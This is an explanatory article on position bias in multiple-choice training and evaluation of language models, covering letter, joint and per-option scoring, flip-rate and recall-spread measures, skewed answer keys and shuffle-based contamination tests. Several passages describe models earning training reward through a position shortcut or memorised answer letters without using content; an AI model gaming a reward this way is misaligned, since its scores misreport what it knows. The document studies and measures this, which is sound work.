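# Answer-position shortcuts in multiple-choice training of language models, and scoring each option separately as a remedy

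## Multiple-choice training and the three ways to read an answer

A computer can mark a multiple-choice answer by comparing its letter with the correct one. This makes multiple-choice questions an easy way to test and train language models, the programs behind chatbots, which learn from large amounts of text to predict how a text continues. In training, developers give the model a question with its options and adjust the model to make the letter of the right option more likely.

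The letter of an answer also marks its place in the list. If the right answer in a training set is third more often than it is in any other position, a model can earn part of its reward by favoring "C", regardless of that option's content. A position shortcut is a learned rule that picks an option by its place or letter instead of its content. One remedy is to have the model score each option separately, without seeing the list, so that there is no position to learn. Whether a given system does this depends on what goes into the model and what comes out, which can differ between systems that look alike from outside.

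### One question, taken apart

Take this question:

```
Which gas do plants take from the air to make sugar?
A. oxygen
B. nitrogen
C. carbon dioxide
D. hydrogen
```

The correct option has a text ("carbon dioxide"), a label ("C") and a position (third). Reversing the list moves carbon dioxide to second position and gives it the label B. The answer key, the dataset's record of the correct option, then has to change from C to B, even though the question is the same. Replacing the letters with numbers changes only the labels. In most datasets the letters run alphabetically down the list, so "pick C" and "pick the third one" are the same rule. To tell them apart, a researcher has to print the labels out of order.

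*Answer, Assemble, Ace* (2024) says that to answer with a letter, a model must predict the correct phrase and then map that phrase to its symbol. *Leveraging Large Language Models for Multiple Choice Question Answering* (2022) uses the term "symbol binding" for the ability to connect a label with the text it stands for. A model without this ability can know the right answer and still choose the wrong letter. One test item in *Answer, Assemble, Ace* states that corn is yellow and then asks what colour corn is, so the model has little to do except find the letter beside "yellow".

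### From text to probabilities

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. Given some text, it computes a raw score, or logit, for every token that might come next. The softmax function turns a list of raw scores $z_1, \dots, z_n$ into probabilities that sum to one:

$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}$$

Suppose the four options of the gas question have scores of 1, 0, 3 and 0. Softmax gives them probabilities of about 0.11, 0.04, 0.81 and 0.04.

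The probability of a text is the product of the probabilities of its tokens. Logarithms turn that product into a sum, so researchers usually work with log-probabilities. If the model gives "carbon" a probability of 0.5 and then "dioxide" 0.9, "carbon dioxide" has probability 0.45 and log-probability −0.80. Each further token lowers the sum, so raw sums tend to favour the shortest answer, as *Lessons from the Trenches on Reproducible Evaluation of Language Models* (2024) points out. A common correction is to divide the sum by the length of the answer.

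Training measures the model's error with cross-entropy loss, which is minus the logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the right answer. The model gave carbon dioxide a probability of 0.81, so the loss is 0.21; if the answer key had named oxygen, the loss would be 2.21. Training then changes the model's parameters, the millions or billions of numbers inside it, in small steps that lower the loss. Fine-tuning does this on a narrower dataset with a model that has already learned from general text, and it may change all the parameters or only a small added part. Because the loss depends only on the probability of the right answer, it is the same whether that probability came from knowledge of photosynthesis or from a bias toward the third option.

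### Letter prediction

In letter prediction, the model reads the question and the labelled list, as printed above, followed by a cue such as "Answer:". It returns a probability for every possible next token, and the evaluator compares the probabilities of A, B, C and D. One step is enough because common tokenizers (the programs that cut text into tokens) encode each letter as a single token. *What Single-Prompt Accuracy Misses* (2026) checked this for the letters A to J in every main tokenizer it used. Some probability always goes to tokens that are not letters, and evaluators often discard it and rescale the rest to sum to one.

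Chat models more often write their answer out. The standard prompt for SimpleBench, a test of 213 questions with six options each, is reproduced by the research group Epoch AI. It asks the model to think step by step and end with "Final Answer: X", where X is a letter from A to F. A script then extracts the letter, but it can make mistakes. In *this-that-model-1.0*, Cheng, Dai and Sun (2026) describe a leading model that appeared to score 0.208 on a task where its actual accuracy was 0.909, because their scoring counted cut-off replies as wrong.

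Fine-tuning for letter prediction lowers the loss on the token "C". When the model writes a full answer, developers can instead use reinforcement learning, rewarding the model if its final letter matches the answer key. Both methods score only the letter, so the words "carbon dioxide" matter only to the extent that the model uses them to choose it.

The labels can also be numbers. *LLM-as-Jev* (Li and Wagle, 2026) numbers the options in square brackets and compares the probabilities of the completions "1]", "2]" and so on. The closing bracket distinguishes option 1 from the start of option 12, so the list can have more than 26 options, and one of the paper's tests used 77. This method is still letter prediction in every respect that matters here.

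### Joint scoring

In joint scoring, the model scores each option instead of outputting a label. It again reads the question and all four options in one sequence, but each option now follows a marker token, where the model produces that option's score. *Joint or Per-Option?* (Stekel, 2026) builds such a system from an encoder, a language model that reads a whole text at once and computes a list of numbers, called a representation, for each token. A mechanism called attention lets each token's representation draw on the others, so the marker in front of "carbon dioxide" carries information about the question and the other three options, oxygen, nitrogen and hydrogen, as well as about carbon dioxide. A small added network, called a head, turns each marker's representation into one score, and a softmax turns the four scores into probabilities.

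For the gas question, the model takes in one sequence and outputs four scores. The loss falls when the marker beside "carbon dioxide" outscores the other three. No symbol binding is necessary, since each marker is next to the text it scores. But an encoder also uses each token's position in the sequence, so the model can still learn to favour the third marker. The design lets the model compare options directly and score them all in a single pass, however many there are.

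### Per-option scoring

Per-option scoring splits the gas question into four inputs. One contains the question and "oxygen", another the question and "nitrogen", and so on. The model scores each input separately, and only then does a softmax compare the four scores.

*BERT* (2018), the paper that introduced the encoder of that name, used this design in a test on SWAG, a dataset of 113,000 examples in which the task is to choose the most plausible of four continuations of a sentence. The researchers built four sequences per question, each joining the sentence to one continuation. BERT places a special token at the start of every sequence, and a continuation's score was the dot product (multiply matching entries, then add up) of that token's representation with a single learned vector. The researchers added only this vector to the pretrained model before fine-tuning it.

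Separate scoring uses the same cross-entropy loss over four scores as joint scoring, and the loss falls as the score for "carbon dioxide" rises relative to the other three. The wrong options therefore affect what the model learns, but the model computes its score for "carbon dioxide" without using them or the order of the list.

A model that continues text can score each option separately without fine-tuning. The evaluator supplies the question and "Answer:", without the list of options, and computes the log-probability of each option's text as the continuation. Researchers call this cloze scoring, after the fill-in-the-blank exercise. *JET* (2026) uses the same kind of calculation and states that the score depends on the answer text rather than on an arbitrary label.

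### A score for each option is not enough

Whether a design counts as per-option scoring depends on the information used to compute each score. Letter prediction, joint scoring and per-option scoring can all end in four numbers and a softmax, so the form of the output doesn't distinguish them.

In *How to Evaluate When You Don't Know How to Evaluate?*, Qian, Samuel and colleagues (2026) test a hybrid format. The prompt lists all four answer texts without labels, and each option's score is the log-probability of its full text as the continuation. As in cloze scoring, this gives one log-probability for "carbon dioxide" and one for each rival. But the model processes the whole list before it scores any option, so reordering the list can change the scores.

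Fine-tuned systems can be hard to classify as either predicting a letter or scoring each option separately. *Releasing the Inner Jev* (2026) adds a head with one output per option, but computes all the outputs from a single representation of the entire prompt. The head starts with the weights that the original model uses to predict the letters A, B, C and so on, so before fine-tuning its outputs are the original model's scores for those letters.

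One way to check whether a design uses per-option scoring is to look at what the model had in its input when it computed one option's score. If the word "nitrogen", or the fact that carbon dioxide came third, could affect the score of carbon dioxide, the design is not per-option scoring. Some systems put all the options in one sequence but block attention between them. Whether those systems pass the check depends on how they handle position, which is covered in the section on isolating options within a single pass.

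### Where each design is in use

Exam-style benchmarks use either letter prediction or cloze scoring, depending mostly on the model. Cloze scoring was the universal practice in 2022, when *Leveraging Large Language Models for Multiple Choice Question Answering* argued for lettered lists after finding that OpenAI's Codex answered much more accurately with them. It also found that models of the time varied greatly in symbol binding. The advice now depends on model size. Qian and colleagues prefer cloze scoring for models of two billion parameters and find that lettered lists become competitive in larger ones. *Global PIQA* (2025), a commonsense test covering more than 100 languages, uses cloze scoring for models without instruction training and written answers for the rest.

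The choice of scoring method can decide a study's conclusion. In *Measurement Artifacts in Trustworthiness Evaluations of Quantized Small Language Models*, Abbas, Zia and Windridge (2026) compressed a 1.7-billion-parameter model by storing its numbers at lower precision, then measured how its accuracy changed on 2,000 questions. Accuracy rose by 9.8 points under cloze scoring corrected for length, but fell by 13.6 points with lettered options. Averaging the lettered result over two orders of the options reduced the fall to 7.3 points, so option order accounted for part of the disagreement between the two methods, but much of it remained.

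Per-option scoring became the standard design for multiple-choice heads on BERT-family encoders. Stekel finds the same method in zero-shot classifiers, which sort texts into categories they had no training examples for. Such a classifier turns each category into a statement and scores separately how well the text supports each one.

The decision models of autumn 2026 include all three designs. A decision model takes a state (such as a support ticket or a document), a question and a set of allowed options, and returns a probability for every option without writing any text. *What Can't Jev Decide?* (2026) writes this output as a distribution $p(\cdot \mid s, q, \mathcal{O})$ over the option set $\mathcal{O}$, given state $s$ and question $q$, from a single pass through the model. This is useful to programmers who need a choice rather than text. For example, a program that sends each ticket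 to one of four queues can use the probabilities to pick the queue, and can send the ticket to a person when the highest probability is too low.

TypeSafe AI introduced the request format with Jev, which it released in mid-September 2026. *Introducing System One Models and Jev* (Almeida, 2026) summarises it as "unstructured state in, typed probabilistic decisions out". Imitations followed within days. *Decision models go mainstream, from Azure to a two-person startup* (Technopolis News, 2026) reports that decision models handled more than a quarter of the AI requests on Vercel's large routing service in October.

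Decision models that return answers in the same format can read the options in different ways. Many of the open models choose an answer by predicting its letter. Cheng and colleagues' model, with about two billion parameters, labels its options (A) to (J) and applies a softmax to those label tokens alone. Stekel's released encoders, from 17 million to 1 billion parameters, score the options jointly. Jev is harder to classify. *Typed Decision Models* (Tang and Zheng, 2026), which audits the early research, reports that TypeSafe has not published Jev's architecture and calls it "neither small nor an LLM". It also reports that, for questions with very many options, the company describes two stages, in which Jev scores the options independently and then makes an explicit choice among them.

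TypeSafe AI's *Introduction*, the documentation for Jev, states that when a request contains several questions about one state, Jev evaluates each question in isolation from the others. This does not establish whether the options within a question affect one another. A programmer can still score each option separately by making it its own question, using the request type Noul, which returns the probability that a statement is true. The gas question becomes four Noul questions, each naming one gas, and the program rescales the four answers to sum to one. Tang and Zheng cite a study in which this method, used in a simulated population experiment, gave probabilities much closer to the true frequencies than offering Jev all the options in one question did.

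## How dependence on position is measured, and how large it is in current models

To test whether a model that reads its options as a list uses their order, researchers ask it the same question several times with the options in different orders. A model that chose by content alone would pick the same text every time. These tests differ in which orders they use and what they count, so the same model can look strongly biased on one measure and unbiased on another.

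### Moving every correct answer to one position

The simplest test is to put the correct option first in every question and measure accuracy, then repeat with the correct option second, third and fourth. A model that favours the first position scores higher when all the correct answers are there. The accuracy gap is the difference between the model's highest and lowest accuracy across the positions.

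Zheng, Zhou and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models Are Not Robust Multiple Choice Selectors*, ran this test on MMLU, a benchmark of exam questions in 57 subjects. LLaMA-30B, an open model from that year, got 53.1% right in the original order, 68.2% with every correct answer at A and 41.2% with every correct answer at D, a gap of 27 points between A and D. GPT-3.5 Turbo scored 14 points higher than LLaMA-30B in the original order, but lower than LLaMA-30B when every correct answer was at A. The preferred position varied between models. An instruction-tuned Falcon model scored highest with the correct answers at D (69.1%) and lowest with them at A (38.3%).

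The test reveals a preference only if the model favors the same position on most questions. If a model leans towards A on half of the questions and towards D on the other half, much of the effect cancels out. The test also misses any switch from one wrong option to another, because accuracy stays the same.

An ordinary benchmark score can hide even a strong position preference, because when correct answers are spread evenly over the positions, the gains at a favoured position offset the losses elsewhere. In *Benchmarking the Pedagogical Knowledge of Large Language Models*, Lelièvre, Waldock and colleagues (2025) moved the correct answers to each of the four positions in 899 questions from Chilean teachers' exams. Some models avoided option D, yet the average score over the four placements was very close to the ordinary score.

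### Rotating the options

Each rotation moves the last option to the top of the list and the others down one place. After four rotations of a four-option question, each option has been in each position once. This takes four runs of the model, whereas trying every order would take 24. Even rotation takes many runs when the list is long, so *Maya a1* (2026) uses every rotation for short lists and a sample of random orders for long ones.

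The flip rate is the share of questions on which the chosen option changes between rotations. For $N$ questions,

$$\mathrm{FL} = \frac{\text{number of questions whose chosen option changes}}{N}$$

A question counts as a flip if rotating the options changes the text of the model's answer, even if the letter stays the same. *One Bias Score, Two Factors* (Ok, Park and Lee, 2026) gives an example from Phi-3-mini, a 3.8-billion-parameter model. The question asks which type of energy a radiator gives off, and the correct option is "heat". The model answered A under all four rotations, choosing heat, electrical, solar and light in turn, so the question counts as a flip. When "heat" moved to B, the model gave it a probability of 0.44 and gave the option at A 0.56.

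The recall spread, or RStd, uses the answer key. Let $A_j$ be the model's accuracy when the correct option is at position $j$, and let $\bar{A}$ be the average over all $K$ positions. Then

$$\mathrm{RStd} = \sqrt{\frac{1}{K}\sum_{j=1}^{K}\left(A_j - \bar{A}\right)^2}$$

Zheng and colleagues introduced this measure because counting the chosen letters can mislead. If the answer key contains more Cs than other letters, an accurate, unbiased model will also choose C more often. They computed the spread from a single order, so the accuracy at each position came from a different set of questions. When the options are rotated, every question counts once at every position, so differences in difficulty between questions don't affect the spread.

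### Five questions by hand

Suppose a model answers five questions under four rotations of the options each, giving twenty answers. Each row below shows the letter it chose when the correct option was at A, B, C and D, with correct answers in bold.

| Question | Correct option at A | At B | At C | At D | Flips? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | **A** | **B** | **C** | **D** | no |
| 2 | **A** | **B** | **C** | **D** | no |
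| 3 | B | C | D | A | no |
| 4 | **A** | A | A | A | yes |
| 5 | **A** | **B** | A | A | yes |
| Accuracy | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.4 | |

On question 3, the model always chooses the option just after the correct one in the rotation. This is the same wrong text each time, so the answer does not flip. The answers to questions 4 and 5 do flip, so the flip rate is 2/5, or 40%.

Eleven of the twenty answers are correct, so the average accuracy is 0.55. The accuracies at the four positions differ from this average by 0.25, 0.05, −0.15 and −0.15. The squares of these differences add up to 0.11. Dividing by four and taking the square root gives a recall spread of 0.166, or 16.6 percentage points. The accuracy gap is 0.8 − 0.4, or 40 percentage points.

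A second model answers question 1 correctly under every rotation, but always chooses A on question 2, B on question 3, C on question 4 and D on question 5. Four of its five answers flip, a rate of 80%. For each position of the correct answer, it gets question 1 and exactly one other question right, so its accuracy is always 0.4. The two measures based on accuracy, recall spread and accuracy gap, are therefore both zero, even though the model ignores the content of the options on four of the five questions.

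Ok and colleagues prove the general relation. Under rotation, a question that never flips is either always right or always wrong, so it adds the same amount to the accuracy at every position. If $S$ is the share of questions the model always gets right, and $h_j$ is its accuracy on the flipping questions when the correct option is at position $j$, then

$$A_j = S + \mathrm{FL}\cdot h_j \qquad\text{and so}\qquad \mathrm{RStd} = \mathrm{FL}\cdot \mathrm{SD}(h)$$

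where $\mathrm{SD}(h)$ is the standard deviation of the $h_j$ across positions. For the model in the table, $h$ is 1, 0.5, 0 and 0, with a standard deviation of 0.415, and 0.4 × 0.415 gives 0.166 again. For the second model $h$ is 0.25 at every position, so the spread is zero whatever the flip rate. A large recall spread therefore requires flips, but flips don't have to produce one. Real models can come close to the second case: Hanna and Feng (2026), in *A, B, C, or Stable?*, found that Claude Haiku 4.5, answering MMLU questions directly, flipped on 22.5% of them with a recall spread of only 0.42 points.

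The flip rate does not show which position a model favours, and a model that keeps choosing the same wrong answer, as on question 3, counts as stable. A flip rate measured over rotations is also only a lower bound on the rate over all possible orders, because some answers change only under orders that rotation does not produce.

### Why an answer flips

*Large Language Models Sensitivity to The Order of Options in Multiple-Choice Questions* (Pezeshkpour and Hruschka, 2023), one of the first studies of the problem, reported gaps of about 13 to 75 points for GPT-4 and the older InstructGPT. These gaps are much larger than most accuracy gaps because they compare a model's scores under the option orders that helped and hurt it most, which the researchers found using the answer key. By this method, the second model in the example above would score 100% at best and 20% at worst, a gap of 80 points,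 even though it is equally accurate at every position.

Their explanation of the flips has held up better than the headline number. They conjectured that order matters mostly when a model is unsure between its top two or three options, and that a preference for some position then decides between them. One question that flipped asked what most items in retail stores are, even when they are on sale, and its options included both "overpriced" and "expensive". More than 60% of the questions that flipped for GPT-4 also flipped for InstructGPT, which suggests that the questions were part of the cause.

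Ok and colleagues tested whether models are more likely to flip, or change their answer when the options are reordered, on questions where they are uncertain. Across 41 open models and 12 benchmarks, they measured the difference in probability between a model's two leading options in the original order. Given one question that flipped and one that didn't, the one that flipped had the smaller difference about 85% of the time. They also found a correlation of −0.95 between flip rate and accuracy, so more accurate models tended to flip less. A high flip rate can therefore come from high uncertainty combined with a weak preference for some position, rather than from a strong learned position shortcut.

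### Offering identical options

A researcher can measure a model's position preference separately from its uncertainty about the answer by giving every option the same text. If all four options in the gas question are "carbon dioxide", the texts give the model no reason to prefer one letter over another, so the probabilities it gives to A, B, C and D are its position prior. The test needs one run per question and no answer key.

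This measurement does not show how often the prior changes a real answer. Suppose the model gives A a probability of 0.4 and each other letter 0.2. If the same preference carries over to ordinary questions, it adds the natural logarithm of 2, about 0.7, to the raw score of whichever option is at A. In the earlier example, carbon dioxide scored 3 and oxygen, at A, scored 1. The preference raises oxygen to 1.7, so the answer stays the same. If carbon dioxide had led by only 0.5, the answer would have changed.

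A list of four identical options is also unusual, so a model may treat it differently from a real question. Another way to estimate the prior is to use ordinary questions and average the probability of each letter over all the rotations, which largely cancels the effect of the content. Ok and colleagues did this with 5% of the questions in each benchmark. In the remaining 95%, the answers that flipped tended to move towards the letters that the prior favoured. On four-option questions, the prior and the pattern of flips had a typical cosine similarity of 0.87, where 1 means that they point in exactly the same direction. Scrambling the letters of the prior reduced the similarity to about −0.1.

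### Telling a preference for a label from a preference for a position

*PageRecall* (2026) describes a question-answering system that chose A 8 times, B 8 times, C 12 times and D 22 times over 50 questions. D always came last, so the counts could reflect a preference for the letter D or for the last position. Rotating the answer texts can't distinguish the two, because D is still last after each rotation.

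An experiment can separate the effects of label and position by changing one and keeping the other fixed. In the gas question, a researcher could move the whole line "C. carbon dioxide" to the top of the list, label included. A model that picks by label would still choose C, carbon dioxide, while a model that picks the top line would change its answer. *Understanding Jev-Style System One Models* (2026) uses this design, with eight presentations of each question, on models that include GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5.5. The opposite experiment leaves the texts in place and reassigns the letters, so any change in the answer comes from the labels.

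When Zheng and colleagues shuffled the option letters, so that B might mark any line of the list, the recall spread of GPT-3.5 Turbo on MMLU barely changed, from 5.5 points to 5.1. When they removed the letters and had the model write out its chosen option, the spread fell to 1.0. They concluded that the letters were the main cause of the spread. But removing the letters also changed how the model gave its answer, which may explain part of the fall. Several other models, including LLaMA-30B, still had a pronounced spread without any letters.

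Newer evidence suggests the opposite for some models. *Gated Against One Model, Open to the Next* (2026) showed three models the options from 400 legal questions without the questions themselves, placed the correct option in each position, and found the bias "positional first and token-dependent second". The balance between position and token bias probably varies with the model and the task. It affects the choice of remedy, because removing the letters can only reduce a preference for letters.

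### The size of the effect in small and large models

The most extreme recent case is in *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (Minder, Moskvoretskii and colleagues, 2026), which trained models of up to 3 billion parameters from scratch and tested them on 678 questions about which of four actions fits a written set of values. When asked for a letter, the models chose the first one about 95% of the time. Neither worked examples in the prompt nor asking for reasoning first helped. Adding up each option's log-probabilities over four rotations of the option order cancels a constant preference for a letter, and scored this way, the 3-billion-parameter models got near 67%. Guessing would give 25%, so the models had a good deal of relevant knowledge that their letter choices did not show.

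The effect is weaker in larger open models but still common. Ok and colleagues tested 41 models, mostly from 2024 and 2025, with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters. On benchmarks with at least four options, the models' accuracy gap averaged 16.7 points.

In *On the Position Bias of Large Language Models* (October 2026), Li, Li and colleagues extended the measurements to much larger models. They moved the correct answer to each of the four positions in about 14,000 MMLU questions and tested eight models under four kinds of prompt. The prompts asked for either an immediate letter answer or step-by-step reasoning first, each with and without five solved examples. The table gives the accuracy gap in percentage points, with the models' own extended thinking modes switched off.

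| Model | Letter only | Letter only, five examples | Reasoning first | Reasoning first, five examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 15.3 | 56.9 | 5.1 | 5.5 |
| Qwen3-8B | 6.6 | 6.2 | 5.0 | 3.7 |
| Qwen3-30B | 8.6 | 19.8 | 3.4 | 1.0 |
| Qwen3-32B | 7.8 | 3.4 | 2.9 | 1.1 |
| Qwen3-235B | 12.1 | 10.1 | 2.7 | 1.3 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 1.6 | 10.1 | 3.4 | 1.0 |
| DeepSeek-V4 | 8.1 | 7.2 | 1.5 | 1.7 |
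| GPT-5.2 | 3.6 | 2.2 | 3.6 | 8.1 |

The main evidence for Li and colleagues' conclusion that larger models depend less on position is the difference between the smallest model and the rest. Averaged over the four prompts, the gap is 20.7 points for Qwen3-1.7B and between 3.8 and 8.2 for all the others, with no steady decline as size grows. When models answer with a letter only, Qwen3-235B has a wider gap than Qwen3-8B, and DeepSeek-V4, with 1.6 trillion parameters, still has a gap of 8.1 points.

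Reasoning before answering narrows the gap more reliably than solved examples do. Without solved examples, reasoning narrowed the gap for six of the eight models, often to less than half. Adding solved examples widened the gap of Qwen3-1.7B to 56.9 points and more than doubled that of Qwen3-30B. Li and colleagues suggest that such examples can introduce their own bias, for instance if some letters are the correct answer more often than others.

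A model with a small gap in English can have a large one in another language. With reasoning but no examples, Qwen3-32B's gap was 2.9 points in English and 29.5 in Arabic, and GPT-5.2's was 3.6 in English and 20.8 in Chinese. DeepSeek-V4's gap was at most 3.4 points in all five languages. Each language other than English had only 1,425 questions, so chance could explain a gap of a point or two, but not one of 20.

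### Reasoning models and the problem of noise

Models that produce a long chain of reasoning before they answer depend on position least. In Li and colleagues' tests, DeepSeek-V3.2 with its thinking mode on had almost the same accuracy at every position. Ku (2026), in *AI Achieves a Perfect LSAT Score*, tested eight reasoning models on 1,037 questions from past papers of the LSAT, the American law school entrance exam, with the five options in their original order and then shuffled. Shuffling did not significantly change any model's accuracy. GPT-5 scored 98.8% with the original order and 98.7% with the shuffled one.

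Ku also counted the questions that a model got right in only one of the two orders. These made up 0.5% to 6.2% of all questions for the six larger models, and 25% to 30% for two small ones with 7 and 8 billion parameters. The small models gained about as many correct answers from the shuffle as they lost, which Ku takes as a sign that they were answering at random rather than responding to position. That balance is weak evidence by itself, because a shuffle moves roughly as many correct answers into a favoured position as out of it. Two of Ku's other results support the conclusion better. No model's choice of letters differed significantly from an even spread. And when Ku asked the small models each question five times, one gave the same answer every time on only 35% of the questions, and the other on only 45%.

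When a model has this randomness, its flip rate means little without a measure of how often its answer changes when the same prompt is repeated. Ok and colleagues measured this by giving three OpenAI models 535 MMLU questions under four rotations and then asking the questions in the original order again. GPT-6 Luna's flip rate of 34.2% overstates its dependence on order, because its answer changed 16.8% of the time when the question was simply repeated, compared with 21.0% between two different orders. The corresponding figures were 1.7% and 1.6% for GPT-6.1 Sol, and 6.2% and 6.7% for GPT-5.6 Terra. Only Luna changed its answers significantly more often when the options were reordered than when the question was repeated.

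High accuracy also makes the effect harder to detect. Every question that flips has at least one wrong answer among its $K$ rotations, so a model with average accuracy $A$ can flip on at most $K(1-A)$ of the questions. At 98% accuracy with four options, that is 8%. *Bits or permutations?* (2026) cites a study by Tamba that tested four commercial models on every possible option order and could detect position bias only where accuracy was between roughly 60% and 95%. A near-perfect score on an easy benchmark therefore doesn't show how much position affects the same model on harder questions.

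Questions of judgement have no such ceiling, since they have no correct answer. *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (2026) gave models scenarios about military escalation with five possible actions in a new random order each time. Over 29,580 answers, a Claude model chose the first action 22.1% of the time, where an even spread would give 20%. The difference is only about two percentage points, but it is statistically clear with that many answers.

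## How training can teach the position instead of the answer

A model can learn to prefer a position from lettered lists in general pretraining text, fine-tuning, reinforcement learning, or the solved examples in a prompt. An encoder that scores options jointly can also learn this preference from the position numbers it assigns to tokens. The easiest cause to quantify is an answer key in which one letter appears more often than the others.

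### An uneven answer key

Suppose B is correct on 40% of the questions in a training set, and A, C and D on 20% each. A model that ignores the question and the options can only give the same four probabilities every time. Call them $q_A$ to $q_D$. Its average loss is

$$L = -0.4\ln q_B - 0.2\,(\ln q_A + \ln q_C + \ln q_D)$$

If the model guesses evenly, every $q$ is 0.25 and the loss is $\ln 4$, or 1.386 nats (the unit of information for natural logarithms). Training lowers the loss by changing the raw scores behind these probabilities. The slope of the loss with respect to a letter's score is $q_j - p_j$, where $p_j$ is that letter's share of the answer key. For the even guesser the slope is −0.15 for B and 0.05 for each other letter, so the first step of training raises B's score and lowers the other three. The slopes reach zero when the probabilities match the answer key, at 0.4 for B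 and 0.2 for the rest. The loss is then

$$-0.4\ln 0.4 - 0.6\ln 0.2 = 0.3665 + 0.9657 = 1.3322 \text{ nats}$$

Learning the position lowers the loss by only 0.054 nats per question, but it raises accuracy from 25% to 40%, because evaluators count the most probable letter as the answer and the model now always answers B. On a test with a balanced key, its accuracy falls to 25% and its loss rises to 1.44 nats, which is higher than if it had given each letter equal probability.

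At the minimum, B's raw score exceeds the others by $\ln 2$, the same preference as in the earlier example with four identical options.

A model that can read has less to gain from the shortcut, and hard questions reinforce it most. If the model already gives the right answer a probability of 0.99, its loss is 0.01 nats, and no rule about letters can reduce it by more than that. If it gives B and C similar probabilities, shifting probability towards B lowers its expected loss as long as B is correct more often than C in the answer key.

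When language models write multiple-choice questions, they often put the correct answer in some positions more than others. *Is This Collection Worth My LLM's Time?* (2025) reports that GPT-4o put the correct answer at B or C about 80% of the time when it wrote three sets of questions. If B and C had equal shares of that 80%, and A and D equal shares of the rest, a model could reach a loss of 1.19 nats without reading the questions or options, a reduction more than three times as large as in the example above. The researchers corrected the imbalance by rotating the correct answer through all four positions.

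Asking the writing model to balance the answer positions is less reliable than having a program shuffle the options afterwards, because it depends on the model's ability to follow the instruction. In *Do Large Language Models Plan Answer Positions?* (2026), researchers told models to spread the correct answers about evenly over A to D. DeepSeek-Reasoner and Gemini 3 Pro showed almost no bias on two of the three tasks, but smaller models still struggled.

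The source file for GPQA Diamond, a widely used benchmark of difficult science questions, always lists the correct answer first. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) describes an interface that kept this order. People chose the first option in 38.2% of their answers to GPQA questions, compared with 20.9% on other datasets with shuffled options. The researchers treat the difference as a position bias, but people who knew the answer would also have chosen the first option, because it was correct. If a developer trained a model on such a file without shuffling the options, the model could earn the full reward by always answering A.

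### Training experiments with the position changed

To show that training data cause a position preference, researchers must train the same model on different arrangements of the data. *Is Position Bias in Dense Retrievers Built In-or Learned from Data?* (2026) does this for retrievers, models that rank passages by how well they match a query. The researchers fine-tuned retrievers on passages with the relevant text near the beginning, near the end, or spread evenly.

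Retrievers favored the part of a passage where answers had appeared in their training data. One test placed answers at different depths in the passage and scored the rankings from 0 to 1. For answers near the beginning, a retriever built on Qwen3-0.6B scored 0.672 after training on early answers and 0.415 after training on late ones. For answers deep in the passage, the scores were 0.407 and 0.702, respectively. Retrievers trained on evenly spread answers had no comparable preference for one place. This is strong evidence that the distribution of training data can set the direction of a position bias, though a retriever looks for text within a passage and doesn't choose among lettered options.

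Wang (2024) fine-tuned language models on multiple-choice questions and varied properties of the training data related to position bias. The work is a master's thesis at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, *Investigating Fine-Tuning of Language Models for Multiple-Choice Questions*. It used LoRA, a method that trains a small number of added parameters instead of all the model's parameters. Balancing the datasets and enlarging them each improved test accuracy. Wang also confirmed that models did best when the training data had the same qualities and distributions as the test data.

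Both results fit the calculation above, in which a skew in the answer key helps if the test shares it and hurts if the test doesn't. But accuracy is indirect evidence, because it can rise for reasons unrelated to position. A lower flip rate after balancing would be a more direct sign that the model had stopped relying on position.

### Storing one letter per question

A balanced key gives no advantage to any single letter, but a model that sees the same questions several times with the options in the same order can memorise the letter for each question. One of four equally likely letters carries $\log_2 4 = 2$ bits of information (1.386 nats, the loss from guessing evenly). If a model can recognise each question, two more bits per question are enough to bring its training loss to zero. For 10,000 questions that is 20,000 bits, or 2,500 bytes, while the parameters of a modern language model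 take up gigabytes.

In principle, two bits are enough to identify either the correct letter or the correct text among four options. But the model can output a remembered letter directly, while it has to find a remembered text in the list and then produce its label.

A model that has stored "C" for the gas question will answer nitrogen when the list is reversed, because nitrogen is then at C. A model that had stored every answer this way would have a flip rate of 100%, but with a balanced key its recall spread and accuracy gap would be zero, like those of the second model in the earlier worked example. Shuffling the options would reveal the memorisation, because accuracy would drop from 100% in the original order to 25%.

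Few models would rely on stored letters for every question. If a model has stored the letters for a share $m$ of the questions without knowing their answers, a random shuffle of $K$ options should lower its accuracy by

$$m\left(1-\frac{1}{K}\right)$$

With four options, a drop of 3 points would correspond to stored letters on about 4% of the questions.

### The original order as a sign of memorisation

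Several tests for leaked benchmarks depend on this effect. *Both Text and Images Leaked!* (2024), a study of models that read text and images, compares accuracy before and after shuffling the options so that the correct one always changes position. A model that relied only on memorized answer letters would get every shuffled question wrong.

Other tests use the probability the model assigns to the text itself. *Training on the Benchmark Is Not All You Need* (2024) describes a method that computes the log-probability of a question with its options in every possible order, 24 for a four-option question, and looks for an order that stands out. *AnesSuite* (2025), a set of benchmarks and training data on anaesthesiology, uses a simpler rule that flags a question as possibly leaked if its original order scores highest. Most models met this condition on about 10% of the questions, compared with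 about 4% if every order of four options were equally likely to score highest.

If a model prefers the original order of the options more often than chance, that does not prove memorisation, because the original order is often a sensible one. Gupta, Pantoja and colleagues (2024) found in *Changing Answer Order Can Decrease MMLU Accuracy* that more than 95% of MMLU questions listed their options in a logical order, such as numbers by size. A model that has never seen a question can still assign a higher probability to "10, 20, 30, 40" than to "30, 10, 40, 20".

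In their main experiment, Gupta and colleagues shuffled the option texts of MMLU twice, kept the letters A to D in place, and counted how often ten open models answered a question correctly in both the original and a shuffled version. Every model scored lower on this measure than on MMLU itself. Llama 3 70B Instruct fell from 80.3% to 75.3%, and Falcon 40B Instruct from 54.7% to 39.8%.

These falls don't show that the original order was easier, because guessing alone lowers the score. The stricter measure counts an answer only if the model is right in both versions, so it can't exceed the original score. Suppose a model knows 73.7% of the answers and guesses evenly on the rest. It gets 80.3% right in the original order. Its guesses are right in both versions one time in sixteen, so it scores 75.4% on the stricter measure, almost exactly Llama's result. The same calculation gives 43.4% for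 Falcon, 3.6 points above its actual score. Guessing could therefore account for most of the fall, and position preferences or memory of the original order could explain the rest.

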